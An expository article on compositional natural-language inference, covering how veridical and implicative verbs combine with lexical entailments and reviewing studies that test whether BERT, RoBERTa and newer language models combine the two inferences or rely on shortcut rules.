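Replacing a specific word with a more general one usually gives a sentence that follows from the original. If you did something with a knife, you did it with a tool. Some expressions, such as "without", reverse the direction, so if you did it without a tool, you did it without a knife. Negative implicatives such as "refused" also reverse it. "John was forced to tango" entails "John was forced to dance", but "John refused to dance" entails "John refused to tango".

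MacCartney and Manning give the example that "John refused to dance" entails "John didn't tango". Their method gets from one sentence to the other by small edits:

1. Replace "dance" with "tango". The relation of "dance" to "tango" is reverse entailment, which "refuse to" turns into forward entailment. So "John refused to dance" entails "John refused to tango".
2. Delete "refused to". "John refused to tango" and "John tangoed" are alternatives. Forward entailment joined with alternation gives alternation, so "John refused to dance" contradicts "John tangoed".
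3. Insert "not". This produces the negation of "John tangoed". Alternation joined with negation gives forward entailment, so "John refused to dance" entails "John didn't tango".

Row 8 already goes wrong at step 2. "John danced" is neutral towards "John tangoed", so the key would label "John refused to dance" as neutral towards "John tangoed" too.

Karttunen discusses a harder example from the same line of work, in which "James Dean refused to move without blue jeans" entails "Dean didn't dance without trousers". Anyone who dances without trousers is moving without blue jeans, which is what Dean refused to do.

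This reversal compares f(s) with f(s'), whereas the composite items compare f(s) with s'. The difference matters for factive verbs such as "know". "Jo knows that Tom tangoed" may not entail "Jo knows that Tom danced", because Jo might not realise that the tango is a dance. But it does entail "Tom danced", so row 1 holds even when f(s) doesn't entail f(s').

MacCartney and Manning built their method into a program called NatLog and tested it on FraCaS, a set of inference problems written by linguists. NatLog answered 70% of the single-premise problems correctly. It rarely predicted an entailment that wasn't there, and its average precision was 89%. Many of its errors were on topics the method doesn't cover, such as ellipsis.

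The join also misses presuppositions. If "fail to" is treated as an exact negation, a man who has no dog counts as having failed to catch his dog. The join therefore gives the label neutral for the inference from "Tom failed to catch his dog" to "Tom has a dog", although any reader would infer that he has one. MacCartney and Manning leave this problem to future work, and Karttunen places factives outside natural logic. The join's labels are more reliable than the key's, but they still need a separate check for presuppositions.

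### How much the errors matter in practice

Several points support Fu and Frank's key. Row 7 is correct for synonyms and passives, because s and s' entail each other in those pairs. If Tom failed to catch his dog, he didn't capture it, and it wasn't caught by him. The 2024 test includes many such pairs, because Fu and Frank selected pairs from SICK that depend on specific relations such as synonymy, hypernymy (as with "dog" and "pet") and the passive. Row 9 is correct for contradictions made by adding "not", and SICK has some of those too.

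The defence for hypernyms is that both sentences describe the same event and the same animal. Fu and Frank label one of their training pairs, "A man fails to catch his dog" and "A man catches his pet", as a contradiction. The label is right if the man is the same in both sentences and the pet is the dog. SICK's contradictions rely on a similar assumption, so rejecting it altogether would be unfair.

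But the same assumption makes row 8 worse. If the pet is the dog, "A man fails to catch his pet" contradicts "A man catches his dog", but the key's label is neutral. The assumption doesn't help row 9 much either. When a man fails to catch a dog, there may be no catch for the other sentence to describe, so we can't conclude that he caught something else.

Opposites are a particular problem for row 9. Fu and Frank's word pairs include "small" and "big", which leave room for medium-sized things. The pairs also include "wet" and "dry", which come closer to covering every case, but a man who refused to wear a wet coat did not necessarily wear a dry one. MacCartney and Manning make the same point about "human" and "nonhuman". Everything is one or the other, but a stone is neither a living human nor a living nonhuman. A tester therefore has to check that the two whole sentences leave no third possibility.

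The best evidence for the key is Fu and Frank's check of 200 randomly chosen items, in which the two trained annotators agreed with the key more than 90% of the time for each type of inference. Their 400 judgments of the composite inferences differed from the key 25 times (about 6%). Fu and Frank attribute about 23 of these cases to disagreements over a primitive and the rest to annotator mistakes, so by their account none was due to the combination rules.

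That is unlikely if the key is obviously wrong on a large share of its items. Rows 7 and 9 make up 16% of the dataset, so a random sample of 200 should contain about 32 items from these rows, and the two annotators would have made about 64 judgments on them. If the annotators found half of those items' labels wrong, they should have disagreed with the key about 32 times on these rows alone. Either most of the items were synonyms, passives and plain negations, or the annotators read the sentences as being about the same event and animal.

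The annotators' agreement may also be a result of their training. They practised beforehand and received direct feedback on their answers. If that feedback followed the key, they may have learned its rule that negative verbs swap the labels, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that the rule is valid. A better check would use people who had never seen the key and report their answers separately for each row and each type of word pair.

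One could also treat the key as a convention, like the rules of an invented game. A model could learn that negative verbs swap entailment and contradiction, and the test would measure how well it applies this rule to new sentences. However, Fu and Frank test each of the nine rows on a model trained only on the other eight. A model can work out the missing answer by logic for rows 1 and 3, but for row 7 it has to guess the convention, and it will lose points if it correctly infers that Tom may have caught his cat.

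## Experiments on whether models combine the two inferences

Three studies, published in 2021, 2023 and 2024, used these answer keys to test whether models that have learned both inferences can combine them. The models often couldn't, even when they got both inferences right separately. But their training data usually also fitted a simpler rule, such as "look only at the verb", and many of the scores are close to what such a rule would give. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the studies are now mainly useful as guidance for designing such tests.

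### Training on the parts

In 2021, Yanaka and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on veridical inferences and on natural inferences, but not on combinations of the two. On held-out examples, BERT got 99% of the veridical inferences and 89% of the natural ones right. The researchers then tested it on the composite items. They did the same with an LSTM, an older type of neural network, and asked crowd workers to judge 960 of the items.

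| Verb | s → s' | Correct label | LSTM | BERT | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| veridical | entailment | entailment | 97.1% | 100% | 98.8% |
| veridical | non-entailment | non-entailment | 0% | 8.9% | 98.8% |
| non-veridical | entailment | non-entailment | 97.1% | 100% | 44.9% |
| non-veridical | non-entailment | non-entailment | 97.3% | 100% | 99.6% |
| All | | | 72.9% | 77.2% | 85.5% |

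In one item from the second row, the premise is "Someone remembered that a cat was playing with a device" and the hypothesis is "The boy was enthusiastically playing in the mud". The premise doesn't entail the hypothesis, but BERT labeled 91% of the items in that row "entailment".

A program that used only the verb, answering "entailment" after "remember" and "non-entailment" after "hope", would score 100%, 0%, 100% and 100%, almost the same as BERT. So BERT's perfect scores in the last two rows are not evidence that it combined the two inferences.

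BERT might have learned this rule because of its training data. A veridical inference is a composite item with a trivial second step, because every sentence entails itself. The training data therefore included many examples of the first and third rows, and none of the second or fourth. Whenever a training premise began with "Someone remembered that", the right answer was "entailment". There were also thirty times as many veridical inferences as natural ones, so BERT could label most training items correctly from the verb alone.

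The result was fairly robust. When Yanaka and colleagues replaced "Someone" with various other subjects, such as "Some economists", BERT scored 2.3% on the second row. When they reversed a random tenth of the veridical labels in training, to make the verb a less reliable guide, BERT scored 17.9%. When they added the large MultiNLI dataset to the training data, it scored 22.3%.

They then added composite examples to the training data, one veridical verb at a time. BERT reached 100% accuracy on the whole test after four verbs, and the LSTM did so after twelve. Accuracy also improved when they left the natural inferences out of the training data. They concluded that the models were matching test items to similar training examples instead of combining the two inferences.

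That conclusion doesn't quite follow. After a veridical verb, a composite item has the same label as the natural inference inside it. "Someone knows that a boy was playing a guitar" entails "A kid was playing a guitar" because a boy is a kid, so a model can learn from that example that "boy" implies "kid". If the added examples used the same sentence pairs as the test, leaving out the natural inferences removed very little information. BERT might have been matching patterns, or learned the sentence pairs from examples with four verbs and combined them with the other verbs.

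### Three ways to divide the data

In 2023, Fu and Frank tested six models with the same 30 verbs: ALBERT, BART, BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. Their benchmark, SETI, has three tasks, which differ in what the model sees during training:

- **Task 1:** the model sees only the separate parts, as in the 2021 study.
- **Task 2:** the model sees only composite items, and the test combines their parts in new ways.
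- **Task 3:** the model sees one part separately and the other only inside composite items.

ALBERT and RoBERTa almost solved Task 1, even in the harder version where the sentence changes between training and testing. This is good evidence that a fine-tuned model can learn to combine the two inferences from separate examples of each. Size doesn't explain their success, since ALBERT has only 17 million parameters, by far the fewest of the six. Fu and Frank's training data had about equal numbers of veridical and natural inferences, which may have helped, but the other four models had the same mix and did worse.

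In the easy version of Task 2, the training data include all four rows of the answer key. For example, a model trains on veridical verbs with word replacements and non-veridical verbs with passives, and is tested on the opposite pairings. The models did well. In the hard version, the training data include only two rows, and accuracy fell to about 50% for every model in every run.

Listing the rules that fit those two rows shows the reason. In this table, E stands for entailment and N for non-entailment.

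| Verb | s → s' | Used for | "And" (the key) | "Or" | Copy the verb's label | Copy the pair's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| veridical | E | training | E | E | E | E |
| non-veridical | N | training | N | N | N | N |
| veridical | N | testing | N | E | E | N |
| non-veridical | E | testing | N | E | N | E |
| Test score | | | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

All four rules fit the training data perfectly, and no other rule based on the two labels does, because the two test rows can be filled in only four ways. The labels don't favor "and", and copying is simpler because it requires only one of the two parts.

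A model that copies either the verb's label or the sentence pair's label scores exactly 50% if half the pairs are entailments. Fu and Frank don't give the proportion, but if it were 60%, copying the verb's label would score 60% and copying the pair's label would score 40%.

The correct label for every test item is "non-entailment", so a model that scores 50% has called half of the items entailments. All six models scored near 50% in every run, probably because they were copying rather than guessing. These scores don't show that the models were unable to learn "and" from suitable examples. When Fu and Frank trained them on a random mix of all four rows, they scored above 80%.

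Fu and Frank also gave the models a few examples of the missing combinations. Two examples, one for each missing row, were enough for most models to improve drastically on Task 2. The researchers found the match between the number of examples and the number of missing rows compelling.

But both examples had the label "non-entailment", like every item in the test. A model that responded to the extra training by always answering "non-entailment" would also have scored 100%. Retesting the models on the two original rows would have ruled this out. The recovery on Task 1 is better evidence because its test includes all four rows, and most of the models improved significantly after four examples.

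A similar shortcut explains a perfect score on one version of Task 3, in which models judged composite items with non-veridical verbs after seeing those verbs only in examples labelled "non-entailment". Fu and Frank point out that a model could get every item right by associating verbs like "hope" with that label.

### What makes a test fair

Hard Task 2 is unfair by the definition proposed in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019). The paper treats a composite problem as a tree of small functions, each taking the results of the functions below it. A training set is fair if it includes every function with every possible input. A learner that only memorises what each function does with each input can then solve every new combination.

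Their example uses "if" and "not". "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If P and Q can each be true or false, and Q can stand with or without "not", there are eight sentences. These four make a fair training set:

- If true, then false.
- If true, then not false.
- If false, then true.
- If false, then not true.

Together, the examples cover "not" with both truth values and, once each "not" is evaluated, "if" with all four combinations of truth values. The learner can now evaluate "If true, then not true", which is not among the examples, because "not true" is false and the examples include "if" with a true first part and a false second part.

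The training data in Hard Task 2 include only two of the combining function's four possible inputs, so the simple learner cannot determine the output for the other two. Geiger and colleagues objected to a 2013 test by Samuel Bowman for the same reason. The test excluded from its training data every example in which a certain pair of quantifiers occurred with a certain logical relation.

Neural networks can do poorly even on a fair test. Geiger and colleagues built a fair set of inference problems from sentences like "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock", with 500,000 training examples and three equally common labels. Four standard neural networks scored between 47% and 54% on the test, although one of them had scored 98% on the training data. Two networks designed to compare the premise and hypothesis phrase by phrase reached 80% and 90%. None of these networks was pretrained, so the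 results don't carry over directly to language models.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, argue that the definition is too strict. They point out that people easily understand sentences with structures that are new to them, and that it is reasonable to expect the same of models. They also note that Geiger and colleagues present their condition as sufficient for fairness but then call it a minimal requirement. Jabbar and colleagues had argued in 2025 that the condition is a requirement, and that some popular tests of new structures are therefore not well posed.

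Moisio and colleagues support their view with an experiment on translating sentences into logical formulas. In the training data, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects, but the test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". A small model with no pretraining scored 0%. The researchers then added another type of long phrase, like "a man painting the spaceship", to the training data. When the new phrases occurred as both subjects and objects, average accuracy rose to 32%, though it varied a lot between runs. When they occurred only as subjects, accuracy was 0.2%. Seeing the new phrases in both positions probably helped the model learn that all such phrases are interchangeable.

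So a model can sometimes generalise to a combination absent from its training data, but it needs some evidence, and the labels in hard Task 2 provide none. The only reason to prefer "and" is the meaning of the words. A person would know that hoping for something doesn't make it true, and a pretrained model may have learned this too. Hard Task 2 therefore tests whether a pretrained model uses what it has learned about English when a simpler rule fits the training labels equally well. That is reasonable to test, but it is different from testing whether the model can combine two inferences.

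### Leaving out one combination at a time

In 2024, Fu and Frank trained RoBERTa on eight of the nine combinations in their three-label key, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this until each combination had been left out once. The next table gives the key's label for each combination and RoBERTa's accuracy when that combination was left out.

| | s entails s' | s is neutral towards s' | s contradicts s' |
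| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive verb ("manage") | entailment, 19.5% | neutral, 73.9% | contradiction, 13.9% |
| Neutral verb ("try") | neutral, 100% | neutral, 100% | neutral, 57.2% |
| Negative verb ("fail") | contradiction, 14.0% | neutral, 26.5% | entailment, 15.0% |

The average was 46.67%. Llama-2-7B, which is about 20 times as large, scored 49.51%. Both scored below the 55.6% that a program would get by always answering "neutral", which is the right answer for five of the nine combinations.

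RoBERTa averaged about 72% on the five combinations where the answer is "neutral", and about 16% on the other four, the corners of the table. The training data may again explain the difference. When the top left corner is left out of training, positive verbs appear in the training data with the labels "neutral" and "contradiction", but never with "entailment". The same is true of pairs in which s entails s'. So anything the model has learned about which labels go with positive verbs, or with entailing pairs, favors a wrong answer. The other three corners have the same problem. For each of the five neutral combinations, a simple rule gives the right answer, either "neutral verbs lead to neutral" or "neutral pairs lead to neutral".

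The key's invalid rows for negative verbs can't explain the low scores in the top corners, because the answers for those two combinations follow from logic alone. RoBERTa usually got these items wrong, though it could have got them right without having seen the combination.

In 52% of cases, RoBERTa answered correctly for the verb and the pair but incorrectly for the composite item. Fu and Frank conclude that it lacks compositionality. However, the model gave the three answers through separate output layers, and nothing in the design made the composite answer depend on the other two. The result shows that the model had the information and didn't use it, but not that it couldn't have learned to use it from a fair set of examples.

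Fu and Frank mainly studied what happens when a model learns one part after the other. When RoBERTa learned the verbs first and the sentence pairs second, its accuracy on the verbs fell from 100% to 81%, and its accuracy on the composite items was 39%. In the opposite order, accuracy on the pairs fell from 94% to 71%, and composite accuracy was 37%. Reviewing 100 stored examples from the first stage eliminated most of the forgetting and raised composite accuracy to about 45% and 42%. The verbs were the easier part, and learning them first gave better results throughout.

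RoBERTa's composite score fell from 46% to 39% on invented words like "blicke", which can't have appeared in its pretraining data. It also got both individual inferences right less often (81% of the time instead of 93%), so the lower composite score doesn't necessarily mean that it was worse at combining them.

### When people disagree with the key

The crowd workers in the 2021 study had their own weak spot, the row in which a non-veridical verb is followed by a valid second step. An example is:

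- Someone believed that a man is jumping off a low wall.
- A man is jumping a wall.

This is a non-entailment according to the answer key, but most workers judged more than half of such items to be entailments. Yanaka and colleagues attribute this to the veridicality bias. The scoring also contributed, because workers rated each conclusion from 1 (definitely not true) to 5 (definitely true), and a 4 counted as "entailment". A worker who thought the man was probably jumping, because people usually believe what they see, therefore got the item wrong.

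BERT scored 100% on the same row because it ignored the second sentence, and doing so happens to give the right label there. The score is therefore not evidence that BERT reasons about belief better than people do.

We can use the percentages in the first table to calculate how models would score if people's answers were the key instead. BERT's overall score would fall from 77% to about 63%. A model that followed the original key perfectly would score 85.5%, and one that ignored the verb and copied the label of the natural inference would score 88%. With these human labels, the best strategy would therefore be to skip the veridical inference, and the test would no longer measure whether a model combines the two inferences.

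Training the annotators seems to reduce the problem. The two annotators in the 2024 study disagreed with the answer key in only 15 of their 400 judgments about veridical inferences, mostly because they took a neutral verb to be positive. If the sample was typical of the dataset, they made that mistake in about one in twelve of their judgments on neutral verbs. The comparison with the 2021 study is rough because the verbs were different, but it suggests that most people can judge by the signature if they understand that they are being asked what must be true, and that testers who compare models with people should ask both of them that question.

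### Learning to combine from a prompt

Current models can learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning. A tester can therefore show a model the parts in the prompt and ask for the whole. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, did this with 12 open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B. They used made-up symbols for simple operations on words:

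| | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposites | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand |
| Swap | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Both | * Eager Proud # | Humble Listless |

Examples of the full combination improved accuracy on the combined task, but examples of the single operations, surprisingly, usually lowered it. Llama 13B's accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples for each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and the more examples of an operation the prompt contained, the more often they carried out only that one.

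This resembles BERT's behaviour in 2021, when it did the first step but not the second. In both cases the model seems to have treated a new combination as another instance of a familiar part. Liu and colleagues found that the models relied largely on the symbols to match the question to the examples. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote the single-operation examples as combined examples with a missing step and marked the gap. So at least part of the difficulty was working out which example belonged to which step.

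Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, also tested the opposite direction, from the whole to the parts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and the smaller FLAN-T5 to pick out the premises needed for a conclusion, using invented words. A short chain might be "all a are b, all b are c, so all a are c", and a longer one would add "all c are d". Models trained on short chains could handle longer ones to some extent, but models trained only on long chains did much worse on the short chains inside them.

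Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a systematic mind would not have this kind of gap. However, a model trained only on long chains may have learned that the answer always contains many premises, which would be another habit that fits the training data.

### Negation and adjectives

To work out what follows from a negated sentence, a model has to know which part of it the negation affects. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave two small models ten solved examples and then asked them to identify that part in new sentences. In "I do not call customer service often", it is everything from "call" to "often". The models had to give the answer in one of four formats:

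| Format | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy out the words | 56.9% | 76.0% |
| Put the words in brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% |
| Give only the last word | 24.5% | 32.6% |
| Mark each token as 0 or 1 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen's accuracy fell by more than half when it had to name the last word of the affected part ("often" in "call customer service often") instead of copying out the whole part. A model that can identify the part should be able to do both, so Qwen either misunderstood the format or wasn't identifying the part. Simple rules of thumb scored about 56% in every format, barely below GPT-J's 56.9%.

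Yanaka and Yamamoto also looked for the skill in the models' internal activity. They extracted the activity that the ten examples produced and inserted it while the model answered a question without examples. This restored 80% to 90% of the answers the models had got right with examples when the task was to find the negation word, but at most about half when the task was to find the part it affects. The models may lack a single reusable procedure for the second task, though its answers were also longer, which makes them harder to produce this way.

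Adjectives and nouns provide another small test of composition. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal, so whether the inference is valid depends on the adjective. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested 12 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on such inferences, and none did well. Five had a weighted F1 score of 33.33, the score a program gets by always giving the same answer when both answers are equally common.

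A simple classifier nevertheless predicted the right answer from the models' internal states more often than chance. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models encode compositional knowledge but that their answers don't consistently reflect it. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples. As the researchers acknowledge, finding information inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses it.

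Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) found more positive results in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*. They studied questions like "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?", including 180 combinations that never occur in a very large collection of web text. People agree on the answers to many of these. People might combine the meanings of the two words or reason by analogy from the fact that a counterfeit watch is still a watch.

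The researchers tested whether analogy is enough by building a program that predicts people's ratings for a new combination from their ratings for similar, common ones. They measured how far its predictions were from the actual ratings, with 0 being a perfect match. The program's best score on the 180 new combinations was 0.25, whereas Llama 3 70B had scored 0.17 in earlier work. The two also tended to make errors on different combinations. Ross and colleagues take this as evidence that Llama does some real composition.

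Their program had only 279 combinations to draw on, but Llama's training data contains vastly more, so Llama may have had much better analogies available. To rule this out, a tester would have to control the model's training data, which is easy with a small model trained from scratch but practically impossible with a commercial one.

### What is still open for current models

The strongest models of 2026 write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. Each proof combines many inferences, and a single invalid step makes it fail. So the ability of language models to combine two inferences in at least some cases is no longer seriously in doubt.

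It is still unclear how consistently models combine the two inferences when they work with ordinary sentences. A proof checker rejects a bad step, and the model can try again, but a model has no such checker when it reads a news report or answers an email. Ordinary sentences also suggest conclusions that don't strictly follow from them. Even GPT-5.2 did badly on the Japanese presupposition problems.

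A tester can measure consistency without training the model, which avoids the dispute about fair training sets. The tester can ask for the veridical inference, the natural inference and the combined inference, and check whether the three answers break a rule of logic, as Li and colleagues did with BERT. The tester doesn't need a signature for the verb, because the check only compares the model's answers with each other.
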